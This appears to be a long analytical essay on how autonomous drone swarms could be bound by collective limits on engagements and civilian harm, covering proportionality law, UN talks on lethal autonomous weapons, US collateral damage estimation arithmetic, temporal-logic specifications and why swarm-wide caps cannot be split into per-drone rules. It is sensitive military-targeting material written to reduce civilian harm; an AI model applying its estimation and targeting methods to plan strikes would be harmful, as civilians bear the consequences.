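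The inequality is sound, but the assumption that advantages simply add up often fails. Say the enemy force in the district can no longer function after losing ten vehicles. Destroying the remaining thirty then achieves little, while the civilian harm continues at 0.25 a strike:

30 × 0.25 = 7.5 expected casualties.

The ordinary strike-by-strike rule can account for changes in a target's value if someone applies it with current information. The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects depends on the wider situation, so the eleventh vehicle may not be worth as much as the first. A headquarters that knows ten vehicles have been destroyed can call off the remaining strikes. A drone that is out of contact may still be using the value that planners gave a vehicle before launch. Because it has no count of earlier strikes, it could carry out a strike that is disproportionate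 even when judged alone.

This is a stronger legal reason for a collective limit than the passage in Kupreškić, because it does not depend on a disputed doctrine. The limit restricts how many strikes the swarm can make on out-of-date assumptions, but only crudely, since a cap of twelve would still allow two strikes too many in this example.

Gillard would handle repeated high harm mainly through the separate duty to take precautions, in Article 57 of the protocol. Attackers must take all feasible steps to avoid, and in any event minimise, civilian harm. They must also take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, a broader term than attacks. Even if no rule caps the total, it can be evidence of whether they met these duties. If planners expected three casualties over several missions and investigators find nine, continuing unchanged is hard to reconcile with constant care.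 The planners would need to find out whether the cause was bad luck, bad estimates or a faulty weapon.

### Strategic proportionality

The legal scholars Noam Lubell and Amichai Cohen went further in a 2020 article and argued for "strategic proportionality". It would require parties to a conflict to keep weighing the overall harm of their campaign against their strategic aims, and to reconsider the use of force if the balance became unacceptable. This would address the gap in the right-hand column of the table, where nobody weighs the total.

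Existing law has something similar for wars between states. A state that uses force in self-defence must keep it proportionate to the attack it suffered and to the aim of stopping that attack. But this rule governs a government's resort to force and sets no figure for the commander of one swarm. The law of war also applies equally to both sides, whether or not their cause is just.

Strategic proportionality faces the same difficulty to a greater degree, because someone would have to decide what a campaign's aims are worth, and governments at war rarely let outsiders do that. A limit on one swarm mission avoids most of the problem because the mission has one commander, a known area, a planned end and a military purpose that the commander can state in a sentence. The commander can decide that this purpose justifies at most three expected casualties without deciding how many the war justifies.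 Strategic proportionality remains a proposal, and commanders have no legal duty to apply it.

### Rules that already depend on number or grouping

The clearest numerical limit is in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions from its ban if they meet its other conditions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

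The negotiators set a numerical limit in advance that does not depend on what a particular attack might achieve. But the limit applies to each munition, so an attacker may fire five munitions with nine submunitions each and deliver 45. A similar rule for swarms would have to cover the whole operation, or a commander could avoid it by launching five small swarms instead of one large one. The ICRC regards existing weapons treaties as indicative baselines for rules on autonomous weapons, but does not claim that this limit already applies to swarms.

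Another rule, in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, bans any bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a city, town or similar area as if they were one. The rule was a response to the area bombing of the Second World War. In 1996, a treaty on mines and booby-traps extended the same ban to those weapons.

Under this ban, twelve radars spread over a town remain twelve targets, even if a commander treats them as part of one attack when assessing military advantage. The commander may not target the town itself and spread munitions across it. In the invented mission, an order to strike identified radars in four cells can be lawful, but an order to saturate those cells is not. The ban sets no limit on the total, however, so forty carefully separated strikes would comply with it.

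The ICRC identifies one existing rule under which the scale of a swarm attack could itself matter. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and it protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. A swarm of drones that attack people but cannot recognise surrender or injury would be likely to strike soldiers who were already out of the fight, and it might leave no survivors where a single such drone might leave some.

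A much older treaty on naval contact mines, agreed in 1907, included rules requiring mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. These rules don't cover drones, but they are a precedent for making a weapon hold fire when it loses contact.

### The number of engagements in the UN talks

The ICRC proposes a limit on the number of engagements as new law to supplement existing rules, but gives no figure. It also proposes limiting the area and duration of use, restricting targets to objects that are military by nature (such as tanks and radars), and banning use where civilians are present. It would ban weapons with unpredictable effects altogether, and counts "certain swarm technologies" among the likely examples.

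Those rules would prohibit the invented mission if the drones selected their own targets in an inhabited district. The harm budget of 3 assumes that civilians are present. The ICRC would allow such drones only where there are no civilians, and would cap the number of engagements as a further protection.

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, first in informal meetings of experts and later in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, came close to what the ICRC wanted on this point. It listed measures states should take to control the effects of these weapons. One was to restrict the scale of an operation, including "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

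For a swarm, the effect of this phrase depends on what counts as one system. If each of the 40 drones is a separate system, a limit of one engagement per system still allows 40 engagements. The draft defines a system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, which could describe a whole swarm, and the limit would then cover the total. A treaty would need to settle whether a swarm is one system or many, because the draft doesn't.

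The word "autonomously" leaves another gap, because engagements may not count under the clause if an operator approves each target, even though their harm adds to the total. The draft also used "should", where a binding rule would use "shall".

During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, Varella (2026) reported for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The experts then produced a revised text in June and draft reports in July and September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They adopted the final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

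It is less clear whether the limit on engagements survived these revisions. When the chair presented the September draft, he said that one of the listed measures essentially followed the experts' 2023 report, with a clarification to make it usable, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The measure's place in the list suggests that he meant the one on scale. The 2023 report recommended limits on types of targets and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The clarification may have added the number of engagements, but the chair did not read the paragraph aloud.

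Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The limit on engagements is not among the listed deletions, so it may well have survived, though this doesn't prove it. The authoritative wording is in the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not the December draft.

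Even if the phrase survived, the report doesn't bind anyone. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. The chair dropped a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted losing that paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing. Later in September, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records the statement.

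The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the draft contained neither, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.

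The conference chair said the 128 participating states are to draft this instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). A binding limit on engagements is therefore unlikely to come from this forum before late 2028, and any one state can block it. States that want a limit sooner would have to agree on one elsewhere or adopt one for their own forces.

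### US Directive 3000.09

A national policy can restrict autonomous weapons without a treaty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and to complete engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other operational constraints that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within those constraints must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

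The directive sets no maximum number of engagements and no budget for civilian harm, but a commander could make a cap of twelve one of the operational constraints. The weapon's designers would then have to make it work. A drone that has lost contact cannot receive instructions from its operator, so its only option would be to end the engagement. The December 2025 UN draft was more specific because it listed the number of engagements alongside time and area, but the directive is an order to an actual military.

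### What a commander must do now, and what is a choice

Under current law, a commander must be satisfied before launching the hypothetical swarm that every strike it might make will hit a military target and be proportionate. Where strikes depend on each other for their military value, the commander must weigh their combined harm against their combined advantage. The law of war therefore already requires a judgment about total harm, but only for linked strikes, and the standard is whether that harm is "excessive" rather than a numerical limit.

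The commander must also take every feasible precaution. This duty may sometimes require a collective limit, although no source of law states this explicitly. It is hard to justify leaving the drones free to make forty strikes if the mission needs no more than twelve, planners can easily load a cap, and contact with the drones is likely to fail.

A commander who programs a swarm with a limit on total harm must still take other precautions. The ICRC argues that a weapon's technical features and instructions given in advance do not by themselves satisfy the requirement to take precautions, because attackers must keep doing everything feasible to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse them from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a crewed aircraft or a remotely piloted drone could do the same job while someone watches the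 street, the law may require the commander to use it.

The particular limits of twelve engagements, four per cell in an hour and three expected casualties are policy. Militaries have often set policies stricter than the law. NATO allowed zero expected civilian casualties in its 2011 air campaign in Libya, and in 2010 its commander in Afghanistan barred strikes where nobody could assess whether civilians were present. Gillard does not treat such practice as evidence of what the law requires. A government can therefore adopt a harm budget of three expected casualties without conceding that a total of four would be illegal.

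A strike can also be unlawful when it stays within the budget. If the target has no military value, a strike with an expected harm of 0.4 is unlawful even if 2.6 of the budget remains. Because the budget is policy, a commander with the right authority can change it, as the Israeli military did when it removed its daily cap in Gaza. Raising it does not necessarily break the law. The exception is a budget that records a legal judgment. If the commander decided that disabling the air-defence network justified at most three expected casualties, raising the figure to six for the same network would authorise an attack that the commander has already judged disproportionate.

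## Writing the limit: what to count, where and for how long

The law leaves most of a collective limit to the commander, including its wording, and loose wording can make a strict figure ineffective. "At most 4 engagements in any one cell in any 60 minutes" allows twelve strikes around one crossroads if four cells meet there. If planners read "any 60 minutes" as "each hour on the clock", it allows eight strikes in two minutes in a single cell. Whoever writes the limit has to choose what to count, over which area and period, whose strikes to include, and who may raise the figure.

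### What to count

A count of engagements is easy to verify, since two people who read the same log get the same number. The log should record an engagement whenever a drone releases a munition, even if the munition misses its target, because it can still hit someone.

A count also works when intelligence is poor. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, which describes how US and allied forces try to limit civilian harm, warns that these procedures come mainly from counter-insurgency and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. The fighting would be larger and faster, and the enemy would degrade the information planners rely on. Estimates of harm would become less reliable, but the number of munitions released would still be just as easy to define.

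A count ignores severity, so a harm budget is closer to what the commander wants to limit, but somebody has to estimate the harm from every strike.

Counting actual casualties would avoid forecasts, but a drone cannot see who is under the rubble, and investigators often can't establish it later. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US military had still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Actual harm works better as a trigger for stopping. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that no Pentagon rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A commander could adopt the pause for one swarm, so that if anyone confirms a grave incident, every drone still in contact stops firing until a person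 has reviewed what happened.

### How militaries estimate civilian harm

Militaries predict incidental harm to civilians with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the US version in detail, but a later, classified instruction has replaced it.

The method has five levels. At the first four, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target, with a radius that depends on the weapon, and checks whether anything civilian lies inside. If nothing does, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and considers a more restricted way of carrying out the strike. Only the fifth level produces a number of casualties. For each building or open space affected, the analyst calculates

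(affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The number of people comes from a table of building types, such as schools, shops and apartment blocks, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 0.25 for people inside a building that only the outer part of the hazard area reaches, and generally 1 for everyone else.

Take a two-storey house measuring 50 by 30 feet, which has 3,000 square feet of floor, and suppose that the outer part of the hazard area covers a quarter of it. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is

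0.75 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.375.

During the day, when half the residents are out, the estimate is about 0.19. The analyst adds up the estimates for everything affected around the target and rounds the total up to the next whole number.

Rounding up is sensible caution for a single strike, but it makes the estimates useless for a harm budget. The night and day estimates both become 1, which is above the invented mission's per-drone ceiling of 0.5, so the swarm could carry out only strikes with an estimate of exactly zero. A budget has to use the unrounded estimates.

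The lower levels have the opposite problem. At the first three, the edge of the hazard area marks where an unprotected person's risk of a serious wound falls below 10 per cent. Ten people standing just outside it could each face a risk of nearly 10 per cent, or almost one serious wound on average among them, and the strike would still count as "low" with no casualty figure. The published radii are cautious, so the true risk is probably smaller. But anyone who adds up these estimates and enters every "low" as zero will miss many of the small, repeated risks that a harm budget is meant to capture.

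Neither problem is a flaw in the method's original use, which is to help a commander judge one target and to show when the decision has to go to someone more senior. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the method should not be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. Doctrine from CICDE (2014), the French military's joint centre for concepts and doctrine, similarly treats estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them. A harm budget turns the estimate into a hard stop, which is a more demanding use than its designers intended.

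The US estimate also leaves out several ways civilians can die, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders that the casualty analysis is "not an exact science". It assumes that the weapon works as designed. It does not cover people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also excludes secondary explosions from ammunition or fuel at the target. Analysts have to warn the commander of the extra risk from old images only if the images are more than 90 days old.

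The most serious omission is probably mistaken identity. According to a footnote in the same instruction, operational experience indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* also lists misidentification as a cause of civilian casualties, along with undetected civilians and unexpected weapon effects. A drone that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one records almost no expected harm.

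### How the harm adds up

Expected harm adds up even when strikes are related, but the total doesn't show how the harm is spread. Suppose each of twelve engagements has a 5 per cent chance of killing five civilians and otherwise kills nobody. The expected harm of each is 0.25, and the total is 3. If the twelve risks are independent, there is about a 46 per cent chance that at least one strike goes wrong, and the likely toll is then five or ten. If all twelve depend on the same assumption, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 5 per cent chance that 60 people do. The average is still

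0.05 × 60 = 3.

Both missions use the whole harm budget. A commander who accepts the first may well refuse the second, so the order should also state the worst outcome planners consider plausible and name the assumptions all the strikes share.

The 620-sector model in Gaza could have introduced the same error into many estimates, and a shared error does not cancel out over many strikes. If twelve estimates are each wrong by about 50 per cent for unrelated reasons, the total is typically wrong by only about 14 per cent. But if all twelve rely on a population table whose figures are a third of the true ones, the swarm stops at a recorded harm of 3 when the true expected harm is 9. The US method is prone to such errors because one density table can cover a whole region.

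The cap on engagements limits the effect of such an error. Suppose the faulty table gives 0.1 for strikes whose true expected harm is 0.3. The harm budget alone would allow 30 of these strikes, with a true expected total of 9, but the cap stops the swarm after 12, when that total is 3.6.

Planners can also leave a margin. If they think a shared error could make the estimates three times too low, they can load a budget of 1 into the swarm to protect a real limit of 3. At 0.25 per strike, that allows four strikes instead of twelve. Better population data would justify a smaller margin and so allow more strikes. The other remedy is to compare old estimates with what investigators later find. Defense Daily quotes a recommendation to recalibrate the US process if it systematically underestimates civilian casualties. Defense Daily also reports that the Pentagon calls the process rigorous and says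 it routinely updates the method with data on weapons and past strikes.

Grave errors such as misidentification need separate arithmetic because they mostly fall outside the estimates. Suppose each engagement has a 2 per cent chance of one. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5 per cent over 12 engagements, and

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 per cent over 40.

The commander can use this to choose the cap instead of guessing it. To keep the chance of a grave error below 10 per cent, the commander can allow only five engagements. That number depends heavily on the 2 per cent error rate, which testers have to measure in conditions like those of the mission. If the errors share a cause, the chance of at least one is lower, but a single fault may produce many.

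### When later strikes do more harm than earlier ones

The sums so far treat the harm from each strike as a fixed number, but the harm from damage to services that civilians depend on isn't fixed. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, puts damage to such infrastructure and services first among the trends in civilian harm that it examines.

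In a hypothetical case, the district has 18 clinics and three electrical substations, each able to supply ten clinics. The enemy uses all three substations, and planners are considering attacking them.

| Substations lost | Clinics still supplied | Clinics without power | Added by the latest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 10 |

If three drones each estimate the harm from one strike as if the network were undamaged, each correctly finds that its strike alone would cut power to no clinics. The estimates add up to zero, but the three strikes together cut off all 18 clinics. Each estimate would have to include the effects of any earlier strikes, and a drone out of contact may have no information about them.

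A planner can avoid this problem by working out the harm from the whole set of strikes before launch. A cruder method is to count each strike as the most harm it could add in any order, here ten clinics. This gives a total of 30 when the true figure is 18, but the method can't underestimate the harm. The simplest rule is a separate cap of one substation for the district. All three methods require planners to decide in advance which targets belong to the same network.

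Indirect harm of this kind is hard to express in casualties. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 legal and military experts considered an attack on a power station that supplied both an enemy command post and civilians. They generally agreed that an attacker must take account of power cuts to the local hospital and the water treatment plant. But one expert described a hospital that had generators and a week of fuel, with no certainty that more would arrive. A commander could foresee some harm in that case but could hardly estimate how much.

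The meeting's discussion included a warning that the apparent precision of damage estimates does not entitle an attacker to ignore expected harm that nobody can measure precisely. A harm budget of 3 that counts only people hit by blast and fragments will tend to lead an attacker to ignore other harm, because uncounted harm adds nothing to the total. The order should therefore list the kinds of harm that the number leaves out and cover them by other means, such as the cap on substations.

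Experts at the meeting disagreed about how far into the future an attacker has to look, and some worried about overburdening commanders. They also pointed out that experience makes indirect harm easier to foresee. After the electricity cuts of the 1991 Gulf War, such effects were no longer hypothetical, and in 2003 the US-led coalition attacked switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations are easier to repair. Most of the experts opposed taking expected repairs into account when judging an attack. The same caution makes sense for a limit, so a substation should stay on the count until somebody confirms that it works again.

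### Where: cells and their edges

A grid of cells is easy to map and to count by, but people who live near a line are affected by strikes on both sides of it. Suppose each of the four cells in the invented mission is one kilometre square, and the swarm carries out three engagements in each cell, all within 100 metres of the point where the four meet. With an expected harm of 0.1 per engagement, the swarm has kept to all three limits: it has made 12 engagements in total, with three in each cell and an expected harm of 1.2. Yet the residents around that point have been exposed to all twelve strikes, which is the concentration the density limit was supposed to prevent.

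Measuring distance between engagements removes the problem. The rule could be that a drone may not fire if four engagements have already taken place within one kilometre of its target in the past 60 minutes. No circle one kilometre across can then contain more than four engagements in an hour. However, the drone needs the coordinates of earlier engagements, whereas a grid needs only one number per cell.

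Planners who prefer a grid can use four overlapping ones: the original and three copies shifted by half a cell, one sideways, one upwards and one both ways. Any cluster less than 500 metres wide then falls entirely inside a cell of at least one grid, so the limit of four applies to it.

The limit per cell has to change with the size of the cells. If planners halve the sides of the cells and keep the limit at four, the district has sixteen cells and the density limit allows 64 engagements an hour instead of 16. Reducing the limit to one per cell brings the total back to 16, but then a radar and a launcher parked beside it can't both be struck in the same hour. With very large cells, the density limit adds little to the cap on the mission. A reasonable size is the area over which strikes would affect the same people, which may be a neighbourhood with one clinic and one road out. Cells that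 follow such boundaries are harder to draw than squares, but they limit the number of strikes that affect the same people.

The order should also specify that an engagement counts in the cell where the munition lands, not the cell where the drone is flying. If the hazard area crosses a cell boundary, counting the engagement in every cell the area touches is safer.

### How long: clock hours and sliding windows

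A cap that resets by the clock can also let through double its limit in a short time. If the cap is four engagements per cell per clock hour, a swarm can make four in a cell at 10:59 and four more at 11:01. Neither hour exceeds the cap, but the cell has had eight engagements in two minutes.

With a sliding window, the drone counts the engagements in the cell during the 60 minutes before each proposed one. At 11:01 it counts four and holds fire, and the cell stays closed until 11:59. This takes only slightly more memory than counting by clock hour, because the drone needs to store only the times of the last four engagements in the cell. Clock hours have little advantage except that people find them easier to report.

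The length of the window is harder to choose. A limit of four engagements an hour in one cell prevents bursts but allows 96 over a full day. A limit of four a day might stop the swarm from engaging a fifth launcher that arrives in the evening. This is a reason to combine a short window, which limits density, with a cap on the total for the whole mission.

A window should be long enough that, for example, ambulances can leave or planners can get a new estimate of who is nearby before it reopens. McAvoy and colleagues list "double-tap" strikes among the causes of civilian harm. In these, a second strike follows the first and endangers people who have come to help. A limit of four strikes an hour does not prevent this, because it allows two on the same street ten minutes apart. The order could add a minimum interval, for example no second engagement within 200 metres for three hours. However,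 a target that survives the first strike would also be safe for those three hours.

Estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call them perishable, and under their method an analyst may approve a target for "day attack only" because too many people are at home at night. If the swarm has used half its harm budget by dawn, 1.5 still remains, but each strike near a market may now use more of it than at night, so the drones need the daytime figures before they continue.

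A limit for the whole mission never resets, so the order has to define when the mission ends. If the order defines the mission as a single flight, drones that land, rearm and take off again get a new limit of 3. Defining the mission by dates and a district prevents this.

### Whose strikes count

The limits in the invented mission cover one swarm. Its commander knows what the swarm was ordered to do, can load the limits into it and can answer for the result. But civilians in the district may also be under fire from artillery, aircraft and other swarms. If three swarms each stay within a limit of four engagements per cell per hour, the people in one cell can still face twelve engagements in an hour.

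A limit on every unit in the district is closer to the purpose but much harder to apply. All the units would have to report to one record using the same measure, and a drone out of contact would not learn that artillery had just used up the hour's allowance for a cell. The available estimates are also incomplete. The US instruction of 2015 does not require them for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and many aircraft cannon, so a district total based on these estimates would leave out those weapons' strikes.

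As a workable compromise, the headquarters above all these units can set a district budget and reserve part of it for the swarm before launch. From a district budget of 8, for example, the swarm might receive 3 and the other units 5. Each share can then be enforced without information about how much of the other has been used. One share may run out while part of the other goes unused, which is wasteful for the military but not dangerous for civilians.

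### Who may raise the limit

One model is the US *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian casualties that commanders received with their rules of engagement. Under the 2015 instruction, if a strike's estimate was above this value, the defence secretary or the president decided whether to approve it, unless they had delegated the decision. The value therefore determined who decided, and it applied to each target separately.

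The Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine by 2018. According to Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, regards such values as "critical" because they require people to discuss, before forces enter a theatre, how much harm is acceptable. The article also reports that Lloyd Austin, a US general who later became defence secretary, was known to give flexibility to field commanders who wanted to strike but were limited by the value.

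A local commander who is allowed to raise a collective limit can do so quickly and may know the situation best, but is also the person under the most pressure to continue. A more cautious rule lets anyone in the chain of command lower the limit or halt the swarm, but only the authority that set the limit can raise it, in writing and with a new estimate of the harm. That authority may take hours to reply, and the swarm may lose targets in the meantime.

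The order should cover self-defence explicitly, because commanders will ask for an exception. Whether or not it grants one, engagements in self-defence should still count towards the running totals. They cause the same harm to people nearby, and if they weren't counted, the exception could become a way around the limit.

### The limit in formal notation

Ordinary language leaves room for the misreadings above, so engineers need the limit in symbols. Write *n*ᵢ(*c*, *t*) for the number of engagements that drone *i* has made in cell *c* during the 60 minutes up to time *t*. The density limit is then

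*n*₁(*c*, *t*) + *n*₂(*c*, *t*) + … + *n*₄₀(*c*, *t*) ≤ 4, for every cell *c* and every time *t*.

The words "every time *t*" make the window slide. If *t* could only be 10:00, 11:00 and so on, the formula would describe the clock-hour cap. For the harm budget, write *H*ᵢ for the expected harm of everything drone *i* does during the mission:

*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*₄₀ ≤ 3.

Software that checks plans or logs often uses *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its symbols include □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ¬ for "not". Standard temporal logic has no convenient way to express "at least five drones". A formula would have to list every group of five, and there are 658,008 such groups among 40 drones.

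Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, solve this by adding an expression [φ, *m*], which is true when at least *m* robots satisfy the condition φ. An upper limit is the negation of such an expression. Let *r* be true of a drone for 60 minutes after it has fired in a particular cell. The density limit for that cell becomes

□ ¬[*r*, 5].

In words, at most four drones may fire in this cell in any 60-minute period. The mission needs one such formula for each of the four cells.

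What the limit forbids depends on whether the time operator is inside or outside the brackets. Let *f* mean that a drone is firing now. The cap of 12 on the whole mission is ¬[◇*f*, 13], which forbids thirteen or more drones from ever firing, whether together or hours apart. The formula □ ¬[*f*, 13] only forbids thirteen or more from firing at the same moment, so all 40 could fire one after another without breaking it.

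These formulas count robots, not events. That is enough for the invented mission because each drone has one munition, but a drone that drops 25 bombs would still count once. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) has an operator that is true when at least *n* events fall within a given time interval, which suits a limit on engagements if each engagement has its own log entry. The logic in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) instead counts the points in time when a condition holds. It could express a rule that a cell may be under attack for no more than ten minutes in any hour, but with one-minute steps it would treat five strikes in the same minute as one. None of these counting operators adds unequal amounts such as 0.1 and 0.5, so the harm budget is best left as a sum.

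Drones' clocks may also disagree. Sahin and colleagues allow for robots that drift out of step by requiring a formula to hold for every drift up to a stated maximum. They note that without a maximum, it might be impossible to achieve anything meaningful. The same approach works for the density limit. If two drones' clocks can differ by up to two minutes, engagements 59 minutes apart may be logged as 61 minutes apart, and a 60-minute window would miss one of them. Counting over 62 minutes corrects for this.

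A swarm also needs a way to obey the formula. In the method of Sahin and colleagues, one computer plans every robot's path beforehand so that the group as a whole satisfies the formula, and the robots follow their paths without communicating. Drones that find their targets during the mission have no such plan, so each must use what it knows at the time to decide whether to fire.

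## Which limits can be split into rules for each drone

A swarm stays out of a no-strike zone if every drone does, and no drone needs contact with the others to obey. A cap of 12 engagements across the swarm can't be left to each drone in the same way.

### The test

Before launch, planners can fix the set of actions each drone may take. The set can depend on what that drone observes, such as where its target is, but not on what the other drones do. A limit is *splittable* if planners can choose these sets so that the drones never break the limit when each stays within its own set, and so that the sets allow every combination of actions the limit permits.

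In symbols, write *P* for the permitted combinations and *A*ᵢ for the set given to drone *i*. The limit is splittable if

*P* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*₄₀,

where the right-hand side means every way of picking one action from each set. A no-strike zone passes the test, since each drone's set is simply everything except hitting the zone.

The simplest limit that fails is a cap of one engagement for two drones with one munition each. Write 1 for firing and 0 for holding fire. The cap permits three combinations:

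(0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Suppose two separate sets produced exactly this list. The list includes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first drone's set and the second drone's set must both include firing. Both drones can then fire while obeying their own rules, which gives (1, 1). The cap forbids that, so no such sets exist.

The same argument applies to a cap of 12 for 40 drones. Any drone could be one of the 12 that fire, so every drone's set of permitted actions must include firing, which allows all 40 to fire. No cap from 1 to 39 can be split into rules for each drone. A cap of 0 can be split because no drone may fire, and a cap of 40 can be split because the swarm has only 40 munitions.

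A planner can check whether other limits are splittable by taking two missions that the limit permits and replacing one drone's actions in the first with its actions in the second. If the limit is splittable, the result is always permitted. For example, in one permitted mission, drones 1 to 6 each make a strike with an expected harm of 0.5, which uses up the harm budget of 3. In another, drone 7 makes the same kind of strike. Swapping that strike into the first mission brings the total to 3.5, so the harm budget isn't splittable either.

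Planners can still write separate rules that keep the swarm within such a limit, but those rules also forbid some actions the limit allows. In the two-drone case, they could let only the first drone fire. The swarm would then never exceed the cap, but it couldn't fire at a target that only the second drone could reach. With the full swarm, they could arm twelve drones and leave 28 unarmed. This rule allows only 4,096 of the roughly 9.1 billion ways for at most twelve of 40 drones to fire. These figures exaggerate the loss, because many of the combinations differ only in which drone hits the same target, but an unarmed drone may well be the one that finds the launcher.

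### The same problem in databases

Database engineers face a closely related problem. A company that keeps copies of its data on servers far apart may want each server to accept changes without first communicating with the others. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when this is safe in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*.

The test is called *invariant confluence*. An invariant is a rule the data must always satisfy, such as that no account falls below zero. Two servers start from the same valid data and make changes separately, each checking that its own copy stays valid, and later merge the copies. If the merged data is valid whatever changes the servers made, the changes are invariant-confluent for that rule.

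If a rule passes the test, each server can check its own changes, and merging them cannot break the rule. Bailis and colleagues prove that if the rule fails, no design can avoid coordination while also keeping the rule, accepting every change that looks valid locally and bringing the copies into agreement. One of their examples has the same structure as the two-drone case. A counter starts at 0 and has to stay below 2. Each of two servers adds 1 and gets a valid total of 1, but the merged total is 2.

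In the invented mission, suppose the swarm has made three engagements when it breaks into two groups that can't reach each other. Each group keeps a perfect count of its own engagements and stops at 12, which leaves it nine more. The true total can then reach

3 + 9 + 9 = 21.

The proof relies on the fact that a server that has lost contact with another cannot detect whether the other has made a change, so it has to act the same way in both cases. A drone that has lost contact and whose last known total was 11 is in the same position. If it fires whenever it is unsure, it will sometimes make the thirteenth engagement, and if it holds fire, it will sometimes give up an engagement that the cap allowed.

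A database can also avoid the problem by never merging its copies. This doesn't help a swarm, because people in the district suffer the strikes of both groups even if the drones never compare their logs.

The result depends on the kind of change as well as on the rule. A ceiling is safe if the servers only subtract from the counter, but engagements and the harm they cause only add to the total, since no drone can take back a strike.

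Rewording a requirement can sometimes remove the conflict. If one server gives employee number 5 to Stan while another gives it to Mary, the merged records clash. If the requirement is only that each person gets some unique number, each server can assign numbers from its own range, and the records never clash. Drones can label their engagements in the same way, so that nobody later confuses two log entries. But no such rewording works for a ceiling on a rising total, because the commander cares about the total itself.

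Most everyday rules are easier to split. Bailis and colleagues found that ten of the twelve rules in a standard benchmark, which simulates a wholesaler's orders, needed no coordination. Coordinating on the rest usually causes delay. Servers in Virginia and Oregon take about 83 milliseconds to agree on a change. A drone could easily tolerate that delay, but messages that never arrive are a problem.

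*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) fits invariant confluence into a more general theory of when coordination is unavoidable. Its central idea is the commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out an outcome no remaining possibility can replace. The twelfth engagement is a commitment because it rules out firing by every drone that still has a munition. Participants can avoid conflicting commitments by coordinating before anyone decides, or by arranging beforehand that only one of them may ever make a given decision.

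The second arrangement is common in databases, where one server owns each record and can order the changes to it without consulting other servers. A change that involves records on two servers still requires them to coordinate. In a swarm, a drone with several munitions could own a cell. If no other drone may fire there, it can keep to four engagements an hour using only its own record of them. That record isn't enough to enforce the cap of 12, which covers all four cells.

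### An experiment with a shared budget

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AI agents. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each checks only its own spending, each can spend 6, for a total of 12. This can happen without an error in either check, because neither agent sees the total.

The paper also tests this on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of AI agents with separate roles. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all using the same language model, shared a limit of 20 commands. Each version of the experiment had five trials.

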